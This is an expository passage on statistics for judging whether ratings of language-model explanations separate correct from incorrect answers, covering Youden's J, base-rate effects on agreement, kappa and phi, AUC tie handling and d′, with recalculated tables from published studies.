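# Measuring how well ratings of explanations separate correct from incorrect answers

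## What does it mean for a rating to track correctness?

Large language models usually give an explanation along with an answer, such as a derivation, a list of reasons or a few quotations from a document. The explanation matters most to readers who cannot check the answer themselves, because it is the main thing they can judge. Developers and researchers collect ratings of these explanations from crowdworkers, experts and other models, and use them to decide which answers to believe and which models to build on. This practice assumes that explanations with higher ratings belong more often to correct answers, which anyone with enough data can test.

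Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime. The model says yes, and explains that 221 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads this and gives it 6 points out of 7. That score is the rating, a term that covers any score or verdict a rater gives after reading an explanation. Someone else judges whether the answer is correct without seeing the rating. That judgement is the gold label, which here is "incorrect" because 221 is 13 times 17.

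The 6 may still be a fair mark. Every statement in the explanation is true, the steps come in a sensible order, and the only fault is that it stops one prime too early. We can't judge the rater from a single case, but with a few hundred questions we can check whether correct answers received higher ratings than incorrect ones. The degree to which they did is the rater's discrimination.

### What raters judge

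Whether a rating tracks correctness depends largely on what the rater had to judge. Many studies ask about the quality of the explanation. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) had crowdworkers rate 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions on eight criteria: whether the text was well written, relevant and factually true, how much new information it added, whether it contained anything unnecessary, whether it contrasted the possible answers, which answer it supported, and how good it was overall. None of these criteria measures whether the model's answer is right, and the explanation about 221 would do well on most of them.

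A quality rating can therefore be valid, in the sense that it measures clarity or plausibility accurately, and still carry no information about correctness. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, define an explanation as plausible if it sounds right or seems believable "regardless of truth", and treat correctness as a separate attribute. Whether quality ratings and correctness go together in practice has to be measured, and the result can differ between tasks. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, studied how the correctness of an explanation relates to the correctness of the answer, which they distinguish from faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer). Their explanations were quotations from a document, scored from 0 to 1 by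 their overlap with evidence that human annotators had marked. On claims about scientific abstracts, GPT-4's quotations scored 0.76 when its answer was correct and 0.11 when it was not. On health questions the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, and the difference was not significant.

Other studies ask the rater for the probability that the answer is correct, or for a yes or no. Of the three kinds of rating, only this one is a prediction of the gold label. A rater who gives the answer about 221 a 95% chance of being right has made a mistake, even though it would not be a mistake to call its explanation clear.

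The remaining option is a preference between two responses. A preference only ranks the responses, and both may be wrong or both right. It is also hard to tell whether people chose a response because it was correct or because it sounded correct. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict human choices in two public collections of preferences, using scores for 12 attributes of each response. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors, but the ranking depended on the source of the attribute scores. Plausibility came first in both collections with scores from GPT-4o, while with human scores correctness came first in one and completeness in the other.

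*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such ratings can differ when the same people give them. The study used HotpotQA, a set of questions that systems answer from Wikipedia text, giving selected sentences as the explanation. For each question, crowdworkers rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that, and whether it helped them understand how the model came up with its answer. Besides ten real systems, the study included artificial ones that combined correct or random answers with correct or random supporting sentences.

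| Artificial system | Helps me decide if the answer is correct (1–7) | Helps me understand how the model got there (1–7) | Answer is correct (higher = more often "correct") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, right sentences | 6.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Right answers, random sentences | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Random answers, right sentences | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Random answers, random sentences | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

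In the two middle rows, the system with random answers, nearly all of them wrong, scored 5.4 for helping people decide, while the system whose answers were all right scored 2.4. The raters made no error, because the right sentences did help them decide by letting them see that the answer was wrong. But anyone who took this rating as a sign of correctness would have trusted the wrong system. These scores are averages per system, and nobody would deploy these systems, so we can learn little from them about how often this happens with real explanations.

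### From ratings to a table

Counting starts with a threshold. Acceptance means a rating at or above the point at which the rater endorses the answer, say 5 out of 7, or simply a "yes". Take 100 invented answers with gold labels:

| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Rater rejects | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row gives the base rate, the share of the answers that are correct: 70%. It describes the model and the questions, not the rater. The rater accepts 56 of the 70 correct answers, a true acceptance rate of 80%, and 12 of the 30 incorrect ones, a false acceptance rate of 40%. (Other papers call these the true and false positive rates.) Subtracting the false rate from the true one gives Youden's J:

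J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate = 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40

W. J. Youden introduced the statistic in 1950 to sum up the performance of a diagnostic test in one number, according to *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions. A J of 1 means that the rater accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one. A J of 0 means that the rater accepts both at the same rate, and a negative J means that the rater accepts incorrect answers more often. This happened in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the incorrect ones, a J of −0.11 (arithmetic). Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to their choice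 of questions and do not expect it to generalise. Figures marked "arithmetic" are calculated from published numbers and are not reported in the cited works.

A rater who accepts everything has a true acceptance rate of 100%, a false acceptance rate of 100%, and a J of 0. In the table above, this rater would still match the gold label 70 times out of 100, close to the 74 matches (56 + 18) of the rater who discriminates. If the model improves until 95 of its 100 answers are correct, the rater who accepts everything matches the gold label 95 times, but J is still 0 because the rater still accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. A rater who tosses a coin, or who rejects everything, also has a J of 0.

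J does not depend on the base rate, because each of its two halves looks only at correct or only at incorrect answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give this as one reason for using J to choose among raters, and add another. Suppose that someone estimates how accurate two models are from how often a rater accepts their answers. The overall acceptance rate is

acceptance = true acceptance rate × base rate + false acceptance rate × (1 − base rate)

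The rater in the table accepts 68% of answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, and 72% from one that is right 80% of the time. The 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 4-point gap in acceptance, which is 10 times J. This holds only if the rater's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers are the same for both models, an assumption that Collot and colleagues state as a limitation.

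J can also be used to compare two kinds of rating from the same people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers. They said whether the answer was correct and whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached it. Among participants who read an explanation that argued only for the answer, the verdicts on correctness give a J of 0.16 (arithmetic). Counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that these participants called the explanation helpful for 84 of the 100 correct answers and 82 of the 100 incorrect ones, a J of 0.02 (arithmetic). Their helpfulness ratings therefore barely separated correct from incorrect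 answers, even though their verdicts showed some ability to do so.

### Leniency and calibration

Leniency is how readily a rater accepts answers, whether correct or incorrect. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 70 are correct. A strict rater accepts 28 of the correct answers (40%) and none of the incorrect ones. A lenient rater accepts all 70 correct answers and 18 of the 30 incorrect ones (60%). Both have a J of 0.40, but the strict rater accepts 28 answers in total and the lenient rater accepts 88. A simple measure of leniency is the midpoint of a rater's two acceptance rates, which is 20% for the strict rater and 80% for the lenient one. Unlike the overall acceptance rate, this midpoint does not depend on the base rate.

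Confusing the two is easy, because a more lenient rater accepts more correct answers and so seems to have become better at recognising them. The conditions that Palod and colleagues compared show both kinds of change:

| What participants saw | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J (arithmetic) | Midpoint (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 57.3% |
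| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 58.5% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 66.0% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 64.5% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 57.3% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, but their own acceptance rates don't support this. The full reasoning trace has the same J as those arguments, but its readers accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect. The summary also raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones. A better reading is that the arguments for and against did as well as the trace without making people more trusting, which may matter a lot where accepting incorrect answers does serious harm. With only 25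 people per condition, the order of the four explanations by J is uncertain.

J also depends on the threshold chosen, so a rater using a seven-point scale has a different J at each threshold. The AUC, which uses the whole scale, is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one.

Raters who state probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are correct. A rater who gives 70% to all 100 answers above is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, since correct and incorrect answers receive the same number. A rater who gives 30% to every correct answer and 20% to every incorrect one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since all the answers rated at 30% are correct. The second rater is much more useful, because a small set of gold labels is enough to show that 30% indicates a correct answer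 and 20% an incorrect one. Gold labels can't make the first rater's numbers separate the answers, because the numbers are all the same. Calibration in this sense doesn't apply to ratings of quality, because 5 out of 7 for clarity is not an estimate of how many answers are correct.

### Four uses of the estimate

How much discrimination is enough, and over which answers, depends on what the ratings are for.

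Someone deciding which answers to trust wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. In the invented table, 56 of the 68 accepted answers are correct, or 82%. If the same rater judged a model that is right only 30% of the time, the accepted answers would include 24 correct and 28 incorrect ones, so only 46% would be correct. J is 0.40 in both cases. For this purpose, J has to be reported with the base rate from the setting in which people will rely on the answers.

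In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers to one question and a rater keeps the one it rates highest. The only rating skill that matters here is within-question discrimination, the ability to rate a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. Sensing which questions are easy doesn't help the rater choose, because all n answers share the same question.

Developers can also use ratings as a training signal, adjusting a model so that its outputs earn higher ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that ratings of separate attributes would work better for this than preferences alone. This use is difficult because the estimate of how well ratings track correctness has to hold for answers the model does not yet produce, and because training will push the model towards whatever the rater rewards, including plausibility.

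Finally, researchers use ratings to compare styles of explanation, often by averaging the ratings for each style and comparing the averages with some measure of benefit. The ratings and the benefit sometimes agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with different kinds of AI support. Explanations from a language model received the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, and people who saw them were also the most accurate, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's prediction. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues, 2022) found no such agreement. It compared two kinds of machine-written explanation, and the kind rated higher on validity and factual correctness was no more useful to a model that had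 to classify the examples.

Neither result establishes whether correct answers get higher ratings than incorrect ones within a given style, which a reader with only one explanation would need to know. The overall acceptance rate is also not a reliable measure of benefit when the explanations differ, because an explanation can make people more or less lenient. In the study by Palod and colleagues, acceptance was 57.3% when people saw only the answer and 66.0% when they saw an explanation supporting it, although half the answers were correct in both cases.

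## Why can a correlation or an agreement rate mislead?

The simplest measures of how well ratings match correctness are the correlation between ratings and gold labels and the percentage of answers on which the two agree. Both depend on the base rate of correct answers as well as on the rater, so they can change when the model improves or when a researcher adds wrong answers to the sample, even if the rater treats correct and incorrect answers exactly as before.

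### Correlation with a graded rating

When raters give a score, say from 1 to 7, we can express discrimination as the gap between the average rating of correct answers and the average rating of incorrect ones. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the ratings within the two groups gives the standardised gap, d. If correct answers average 5 points, incorrect ones average 4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 point, then d is 1. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, show how d and the base rate p together determine the correlation r:

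r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The product p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers are correct, and it shrinks as correct answers become very common or very rare. A smaller product means a smaller correlation. With d fixed at 1, the correlation falls by more than half between a base rate of 50% and one of 95% (arithmetic):

| Base rate | p(1 − p) | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 20% |
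| 90% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with correctness. When 95 of 100 answers are correct, nearly all the variation is among the correct answers. The five incorrect answers still get ratings one point lower on average, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total variation.

Someone who compares two raters by their correlations could easily pick the worse one if the share of correct answers differs between them. A rater with a d of 0.5 gets a correlation of 0.24 when half the answers are correct, while one with a d of 1 gets only 0.21 when 95% are correct (arithmetic). McGrath and Meyer point out that r and d always give the same ranking when the base rates are equal, but not necessarily when they differ. In one of their examples, neuropsychological testing for dementia, patients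 and healthy people differ by an average d of 1.87. The correlation would be 0.68 if half of the people tested had dementia, 0.49 if 10% had it, and 0.30 if 3% had it, which is the rate they give for people over 65.

The formula assumes that ratings vary equally within the two groups, and McGrath and Meyer note that it is not exact otherwise. The assumption fails if raters give almost every correct answer a 6 or 7 but spread their ratings of incorrect answers over the whole scale. A separate problem is that a correlation over many questions also reflects differences in how hard the questions are.

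### Agreement, kappa and phi

With accept-or-reject ratings, the agreement rate is an average of how well the rater does on correct answers and how well on incorrect ones, weighted by how common each kind is:

agreement = true acceptance rate × p + (1 − false acceptance rate) × (1 − p)

If most answers are correct, this formula favors lenient raters. The strict rater (acceptance rates of 40% and 0%) and the lenient one (100% and 60%) have the same J. But when 70% of the answers are correct, the strict rater would agree with the gold label 58% of the time and the lenient one 82%. When 30% are correct, these figures are reversed. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), which studies models that predict properties of chemicals such as toxicity, shows that the base rate drops out of the formula only if the two rates it averages are equal. For a rater, this means accepting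 correct answers at the same rate as rejecting incorrect ones.

Researchers often try to repair the agreement rate by correcting it for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by working out how often rater and gold label would agree if they were unrelated:

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where q is the overall acceptance rate. Another option is phi, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Machine-learning papers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive its relation to J:

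phi = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Neither of them removes the base rate. The next table follows a single rater, with a true acceptance rate of 80% and a false acceptance rate of 40%, through four samples (arithmetic):

| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Phi | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 79% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

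As the model gets better, agreement goes up while kappa and phi go down, even if the rater hasn't changed. A researcher could mistake either trend for a change in the rater. Phi also depends on the rater's leniency. At a base rate of 70%, it is 0.41 for the strict rater above and 0.56 for the lenient one (arithmetic).

A phi near zero also doesn't mean that the rater is guessing. Chicco and colleagues imagine students who copy some of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. The students' J equals the share of answers they copied, however many of the right answers are "yes", but their phi can differ considerably from that share.

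A change in the base rate can hide a real improvement. In an invented example from Guesné and colleagues, a model correctly classifies 68% of the positive cases and 85% of the negative ones. The researchers then drop the half of the test set that lies outside the model's range, and both figures improve, to 71% and 89%. But dropping those cases also raises the share of positives from 60% to 90%, so phi falls from 0.52 to 0.38 and agreement falls from 74.8% to 72.8% (calculated from these figures). Removing confusing questions from a study of explanations could cause the same problem.

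Agreement and J can rank two raters differently, as an example from Collot and colleagues shows. Two automatic judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher agreement rate, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues call the first judge the right choice, which holds for their purpose of comparing how often different models break the rules. Someone who only wanted the fewest mistakes on this sample would prefer the second, which made 105 mistakes to the first's 153 (arithmetic).

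They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with randomly drawn acceptance rates. Balanced accuracy, which ranks judges exactly as J does, picked the judge that was best at ranking models in 75.2% of these choices, and agreement picked it in 67.5%. This modest advantage comes from simulated judges that were often much worse than any people would use.

### A published table, recalculated

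Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, asked whether good explanations go with correct answers. The models are long out of date, but the results show how much agreement and discrimination can differ in real data. In each setting, they had language models answer 250 test examples and explain each answer, either before giving it (explain-then-predict) or afterwards (predict-then-explain). They recorded whether each explanation was factual (grounded in the text the model had read) and whether it was consistent (the answer followed from it). For each setting, they published the percentage of examples on which such a verdict matched the correctness of the answer.

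The authors used a rule to judge explanations on one dataset and judged them themselves on the other two. The first dataset was synthetic, with short texts such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle. Danielle is a student" mixed with similar sentences about other people, and questions such as who hangs out with a student. An explanation counted as factual if both of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the text. The other two datasets were a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added and E-SNLI, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

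The published percentages are enough to rebuild the counts. On the synthetic set, text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, gave 215 correct answers and 229 factual explanations when it explained first, and the two matched 228 times. Adding these three numbers counts every example once, except those that were both correct and factual, which it counts three times. So (215 + 229 + 228 − 250) / 2 = 211 examples were both, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The same method works for OPT, an open model from Meta, and for an older GPT-3 model, InstructGPT. Treating "factual" as acceptance gives the following (counts and the last four rows: arithmetic):

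| | text-davinci-002, synthetic, explains first | InstructGPT, HotpotQA, explains first | OPT, synthetic, answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and factual | 211 | 152 | 91 |
| Correct, not factual | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Incorrect but factual | 18 | 47 | 69 |
| Incorrect, not factual | 17 | 48 | 82 |
| Base rate | 86.0% | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| Agreement | 91.2% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| True acceptance rate | 98.1% | 98.1% | 91.9% |
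| False acceptance rate | 51.4% | 49.5% | 45.7% |
| J | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.462 |
| Phi | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

J for factuality is practically the same for text-davinci-002 and OPT, although agreement makes factuality look like an excellent sign of correctness for text-davinci-002 and a mediocre one for OPT. If text-davinci-002 had been right as rarely as OPT, with its acceptance rates unchanged, its agreement would have been 68.2% (arithmetic), slightly below OPT's. The J values are this close partly by luck, since text-davinci-002 gave only 35 incorrect answers and a rough 95% interval for its J is 0.30 to 0.63 (arithmetic). But the data provide no evidence that factuality separated correct from incorrect answers better for one model than for the other.

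Ye and Durrett compare the 80.0% on HotpotQA with the 62.0% of answers that were correct, which is the agreement a rater would get by accepting everything. This is a sensible check, but the margin also depends on the base rate. Agreement from factuality exceeds the better of accepting everything and rejecting everything by 18.0 points on HotpotQA, 8.8 for OPT and 5.2 for text-davinci-002 (arithmetic), although J is nearly the same each time. The 80.0% also reflects a mix of questions that Ye and Durrett constructed, because they chose the HotpotQA questions so that GPT-3, prompted without explanations, got exactly half of them right.

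On E-SNLI the agreement rate is even less informative. A typical explanation there is "not every person is a girl", which supports the answer that a sentence about a person neither implies nor rules out that the person is a girl. The authors found 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations consistent with its answers. Its accuracy was 62.0%, and so was the agreement between consistency and correctness, as expected of a rater who accepts almost everything. J is about 0 (arithmetic). This value is approximate because the published figures imply that 153.5 examples were both correct and consistent, so at least one figure must be slightly off. Changing any one of them by a single example keeps J between −0.01 and 0.02 (arithmetic). Only three explanations were inconsistent, too few to tell whether inconsistency makes an incorrect answer more likely on this task. But the high consistency rate did not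 show that the answers were correct, since almost all the incorrect answers had consistent explanations too.

The study does show that an explanation's factuality helped predict whether the answer was correct in several settings. In the three columns above, about half of the incorrect answers had nonfactual explanations, while correct answers rarely did. Ye and Durrett also tested this directly on the synthetic set by going through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each question and choosing the first with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

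These verdicts came from checking explanations against a text that contained the answer. Readers who judge an explanation only by their impression of it may do much worse. On HotpotQA, the authors judged both the correctness of the answers and the factuality of the explanations, so the two judgements may have influenced each other. The rule used for the synthetic set avoids that problem.

### When the base rate should count

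The base rate of correct answers matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. In the table above, 211 of text-davinci-002's 229 factual explanations (92%) came with a correct answer, compared with 91 of OPT's 160 (57%). A reader would be right to trust a factual explanation from text-davinci-002 more, even though factuality separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well for both models.

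The rater who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones shows how quickly these chances move (arithmetic):

| Base rate | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 82% | 44% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 95% | 97% | 86% |

We can get these numbers quickly from the odds, the number of correct answers for each incorrect one. Acceptance multiplies the odds by the true acceptance rate divided by the false one, here 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Rejection multiplies them by the ratio of the rejection rates, 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. At a base rate of 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and become 18 to 1 after acceptance or 3 to 1 after rejection.

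So when 90% of answers are correct, an answer this rater rejects is still probably correct. Out of 100 answers, the rater rejects 24, 18 correct and 6 wrong. Discarding them all would lose three correct answers for every wrong one removed, which only makes sense if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as losing a correct one. Rechecking them is a better idea, because they contain 6 of the 10 errors.

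J alone would not reveal any of this. In an extreme example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels 90% of 100,000 positive cases and 9 of 10 negative ones. Its J is 0.8, but only 9 of the 10,009 cases it labels negative really are. Phi is 0.03, low enough for a user to notice the problem. Chicco and colleagues recommend phi because it is high only if the classifier does well on both kinds of case and both its positive and its negative labels are usually right. But they advise against using phi to compare classifiers tested on different datasets, and recommend J for that.

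J can also be the same for a strict rater and a lenient one. In a calculated example where 70% of answers are correct, every answer the strict rater accepts is correct, but so are 58% of those it rejects. The lenient rater's accepted answers are 80% correct, and its rejected ones are all incorrect. Someone who must avoid accepting a wrong answer needs the strict rater, while someone who wants to discard only answers that are certain to be wrong needs the lenient one, so there is reason to publish the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers as well as J.

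McGrath and Meyer make a similar case for the correlation. They cite a textbook that puts the correlation between smoking and lung cancer at about 0.10, even though smokers have about 11 times the risk of nonsmokers. The correlation is low because most smokers never get lung cancer, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous smoking is but a fair measure of how well smoking predicts who will fall ill. A correlation between ratings and correctness can likewise show how well ratings predict correctness, if the sample has the same base rate of correct answers as the setting where people will use the ratings. Many samples don't, because researchers often deliberately include equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on evaluating AI in medical imaging, advises checking for this kind of mismatch before applying a study's results to patients.

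### What carries over to another model

If only the base rate changes, J, d, d′, the AUC and the two acceptance rates stay the same. Agreement, kappa, phi, the correlation, and the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are correct have to be recomputed for the new model. For accept-or-reject ratings, they can be computed from just the two acceptance rates and the new base rate.

Where nobody has gold labels for the new model's answers, the overall acceptance rate gives an estimate of the base rate:

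base rate = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / J

If the rater above accepts 76% of a new model's answers, the estimated base rate is (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 90%. Dividing by a J of 0.40 magnifies errors, so a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimated base rate.

This assumes that the rater's acceptance rates are the same for both models. A better model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, which raises the false acceptance rate and lowers J. J can also vary widely for the same model. On Ye and Durrett's synthetic set, J for factuality was 0.46 when OPT answered first and 0.15 when it explained first, and about 0.8 when InstructGPT answered first (arithmetic).

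## Which measure of discrimination suits which rating?

J describes a rater at a single threshold, but ratings on a scale can be split at several thresholds. The common measures of discrimination differ mainly in how they treat the threshold, and they can rank the same raters differently.

### The ROC curve and the AUC

Suppose that a rater scores 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from 1 to 5 (invented figures):

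| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Incorrect answers | 25 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

If only a 5 counts as acceptance, the rater accepts 40% of the correct answers and 25% of the incorrect ones. If a 4 is enough, the rates rise to 70% and 55%. Each threshold gives another pair (arithmetic):

| Lowest rating that counts as acceptance | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
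|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 70% | 55% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the true acceptance rate on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the rater accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where the rater accepts everything. A rater with no discrimination stays on the diagonal between these corners, and J is the height of the curve above that diagonal.

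The AUC is the area under the curve. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas of the five strips under the lines add up to 0.05 + 0.165 + 0.155 + 0.135 + 0.0975 = 0.6025. We can get the same number by comparing the ratings in all 10,000 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in 4,825 pairs and the lower rating in 2,775, and the other 2,400 are ties. If we count each tie as half a point, the AUC is (4,825 + 1,200) / 10,000 = 0.6025.

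The AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so it works well for ratings of clarity or persuasiveness, where the step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. It also doesn't require choosing a threshold for acceptance in advance. However, a given rating has to mean the same thing throughout the data, which isn't true if we pool the ratings of strict and lenient people.

### Ties

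If we counted ties as losses, the AUC of the ratings above would be 0.48 instead of 0.60. That looks worse than chance, although the correct answers have the higher average rating. If we left out tied pairs, the AUC would be 0.63. A paper that reports an AUC for a short scale therefore has to state how it handled ties.

Half credit for ties is standard because a rater who gives every answer the same mark then gets an AUC of 0.5, as a rater with no discrimination should. Without credit for ties, this rater would get 0. If ties were left out instead, a rater who gives one correct answer a 5 and every other answer a 3 would get a perfect AUC of 1, because only pairs that include the 5 would count.

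Yes-or-no ratings produce the most ties. A rater who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones has an AUC of 0.70 if ties get half credit and 0.48 if they get none. Ties are also common when models state their confidence as a number. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) notes that these numbers cluster near the top of the scale. If 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones get the top mark, at least 64% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer are ties.

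Published definitions of the AUC don't always mention ties. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the AUC as the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, divided by the number of permissible pairs. Read literally, this gives tied pairs no credit, unless "permissible" excludes them.

### Balanced accuracy and J at a fixed threshold

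For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC adds nothing to J. With a single threshold and half credit for ties, it equals (1 + J) / 2. This is also the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected, so all three measures rank raters identically. But it is unfair to compare a yes-or-no rater's AUC with that of someone who used a longer scale. Reducing the five-point ratings above to "4 or more" and "3 or less" would lower their AUC from 0.60 to 0.575 (our calculation), although the rater's judgements would be the same.

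J and balanced accuracy are the right measures when the threshold is fixed, for example because an interface offers only "accept" and "reject". They give equal weight to a one-point rise in the true acceptance rate and a one-point fall in the false acceptance rate. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing raters but often poor for choosing a threshold. If correct answers are nine times as common as incorrect ones, the threshold with the highest J is the best one only if accepting an incorrect answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

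Machine-learning papers often report F1 instead, which combines the true acceptance rate (recall) with the share of accepted answers that are correct (precision). F1 ignores the incorrect answers that a rater rejects, so it favours lenient raters. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) includes a baseline that accepts every answer. Because 81% of the answers were correct, the baseline got an F1 of 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 of a language model used as a judge. The baseline's AUC was 0.50, while the judge's was 0.72.

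The same problem affects the results of Palod and colleagues. Explanations that argued only for the answer had a higher F1 than explanations that argued for and against it (0.643 versus 0.631), but a lower J. The highest F1 in any condition was 0.658, for the full reasoning trace. Because half of the answers were correct, a participant who accepted every answer without reading the explanation would have had an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1).

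### What d′ assumes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise, tries to separate discrimination from leniency. It assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of some strength, and that the rater accepts the answer if the impression is above a threshold. The impressions left by correct answers and those left by incorrect ones form two normal distributions. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). In its usual form, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) sets out, the theory also assumes that the two distributions are equally wide. Then two acceptance rates are enough to calculate both d′ and the position of the threshold, called the criterion c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

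d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. A positive c means the rater is strict, and a negative c means the rater is lenient. d′ estimates the same kind of standardised gap as d but requires only verdicts, not scores.

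In the five-point example, d′ is 0.42, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.36 at the four thresholds, from the strictest to the most lenient, while J falls from 0.15 to 0.05 (arithmetic). Estimating d′ from the AUC, as √2 × z(AUC), gives 0.37, and so does calculating the standardised gap directly from the scores (arithmetic). When the values agree this well, one d′ describes the rater at any threshold. If d′ rises or falls steadily along the scale, the two distributions probably differ in width, and a d′ measured at one threshold won't hold at another.

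Converting the AUC to d′ is useful when the rater is a model. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether language models recognise AI-written texts, calculated d′ from a graded preference between the two possible answers. This measures how well the model orders the texts even when its final verdict hardly varies. A model that rates nearly every answer "yes" has a J close to 0, but it may still assign "yes" a higher probability when the answer is correct.

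J stays constant if raters instead recognise some answers as correct or incorrect and guess on the rest. Suppose a rater recognises 40% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. If the rater rejects every doubtful answer, they accept 40% of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. If they accept every doubtful answer, the rates are 100% and 60%. These are the rates of the strict and lenient raters from the earlier examples, and J is 0.40 for both, as it is for any policy in between. But d′ works out to 1.05 when the rater accepts half of the doubtful answers, and it grows without limit towards either extreme.

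Leniency can leave either d′ or J unchanged, depending on how the rater becomes more lenient. d′ stays the same if the rater lowers a threshold on a graded impression, while J stays the same if the rater only guesses "correct" more often. Graded ratings can help decide between these accounts, since the first predicts a curved ROC and the second a straight line. People's impressions of an explanation are probably closer to the first account, because an explanation can be more or less convincing.

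### The same J with a different d′

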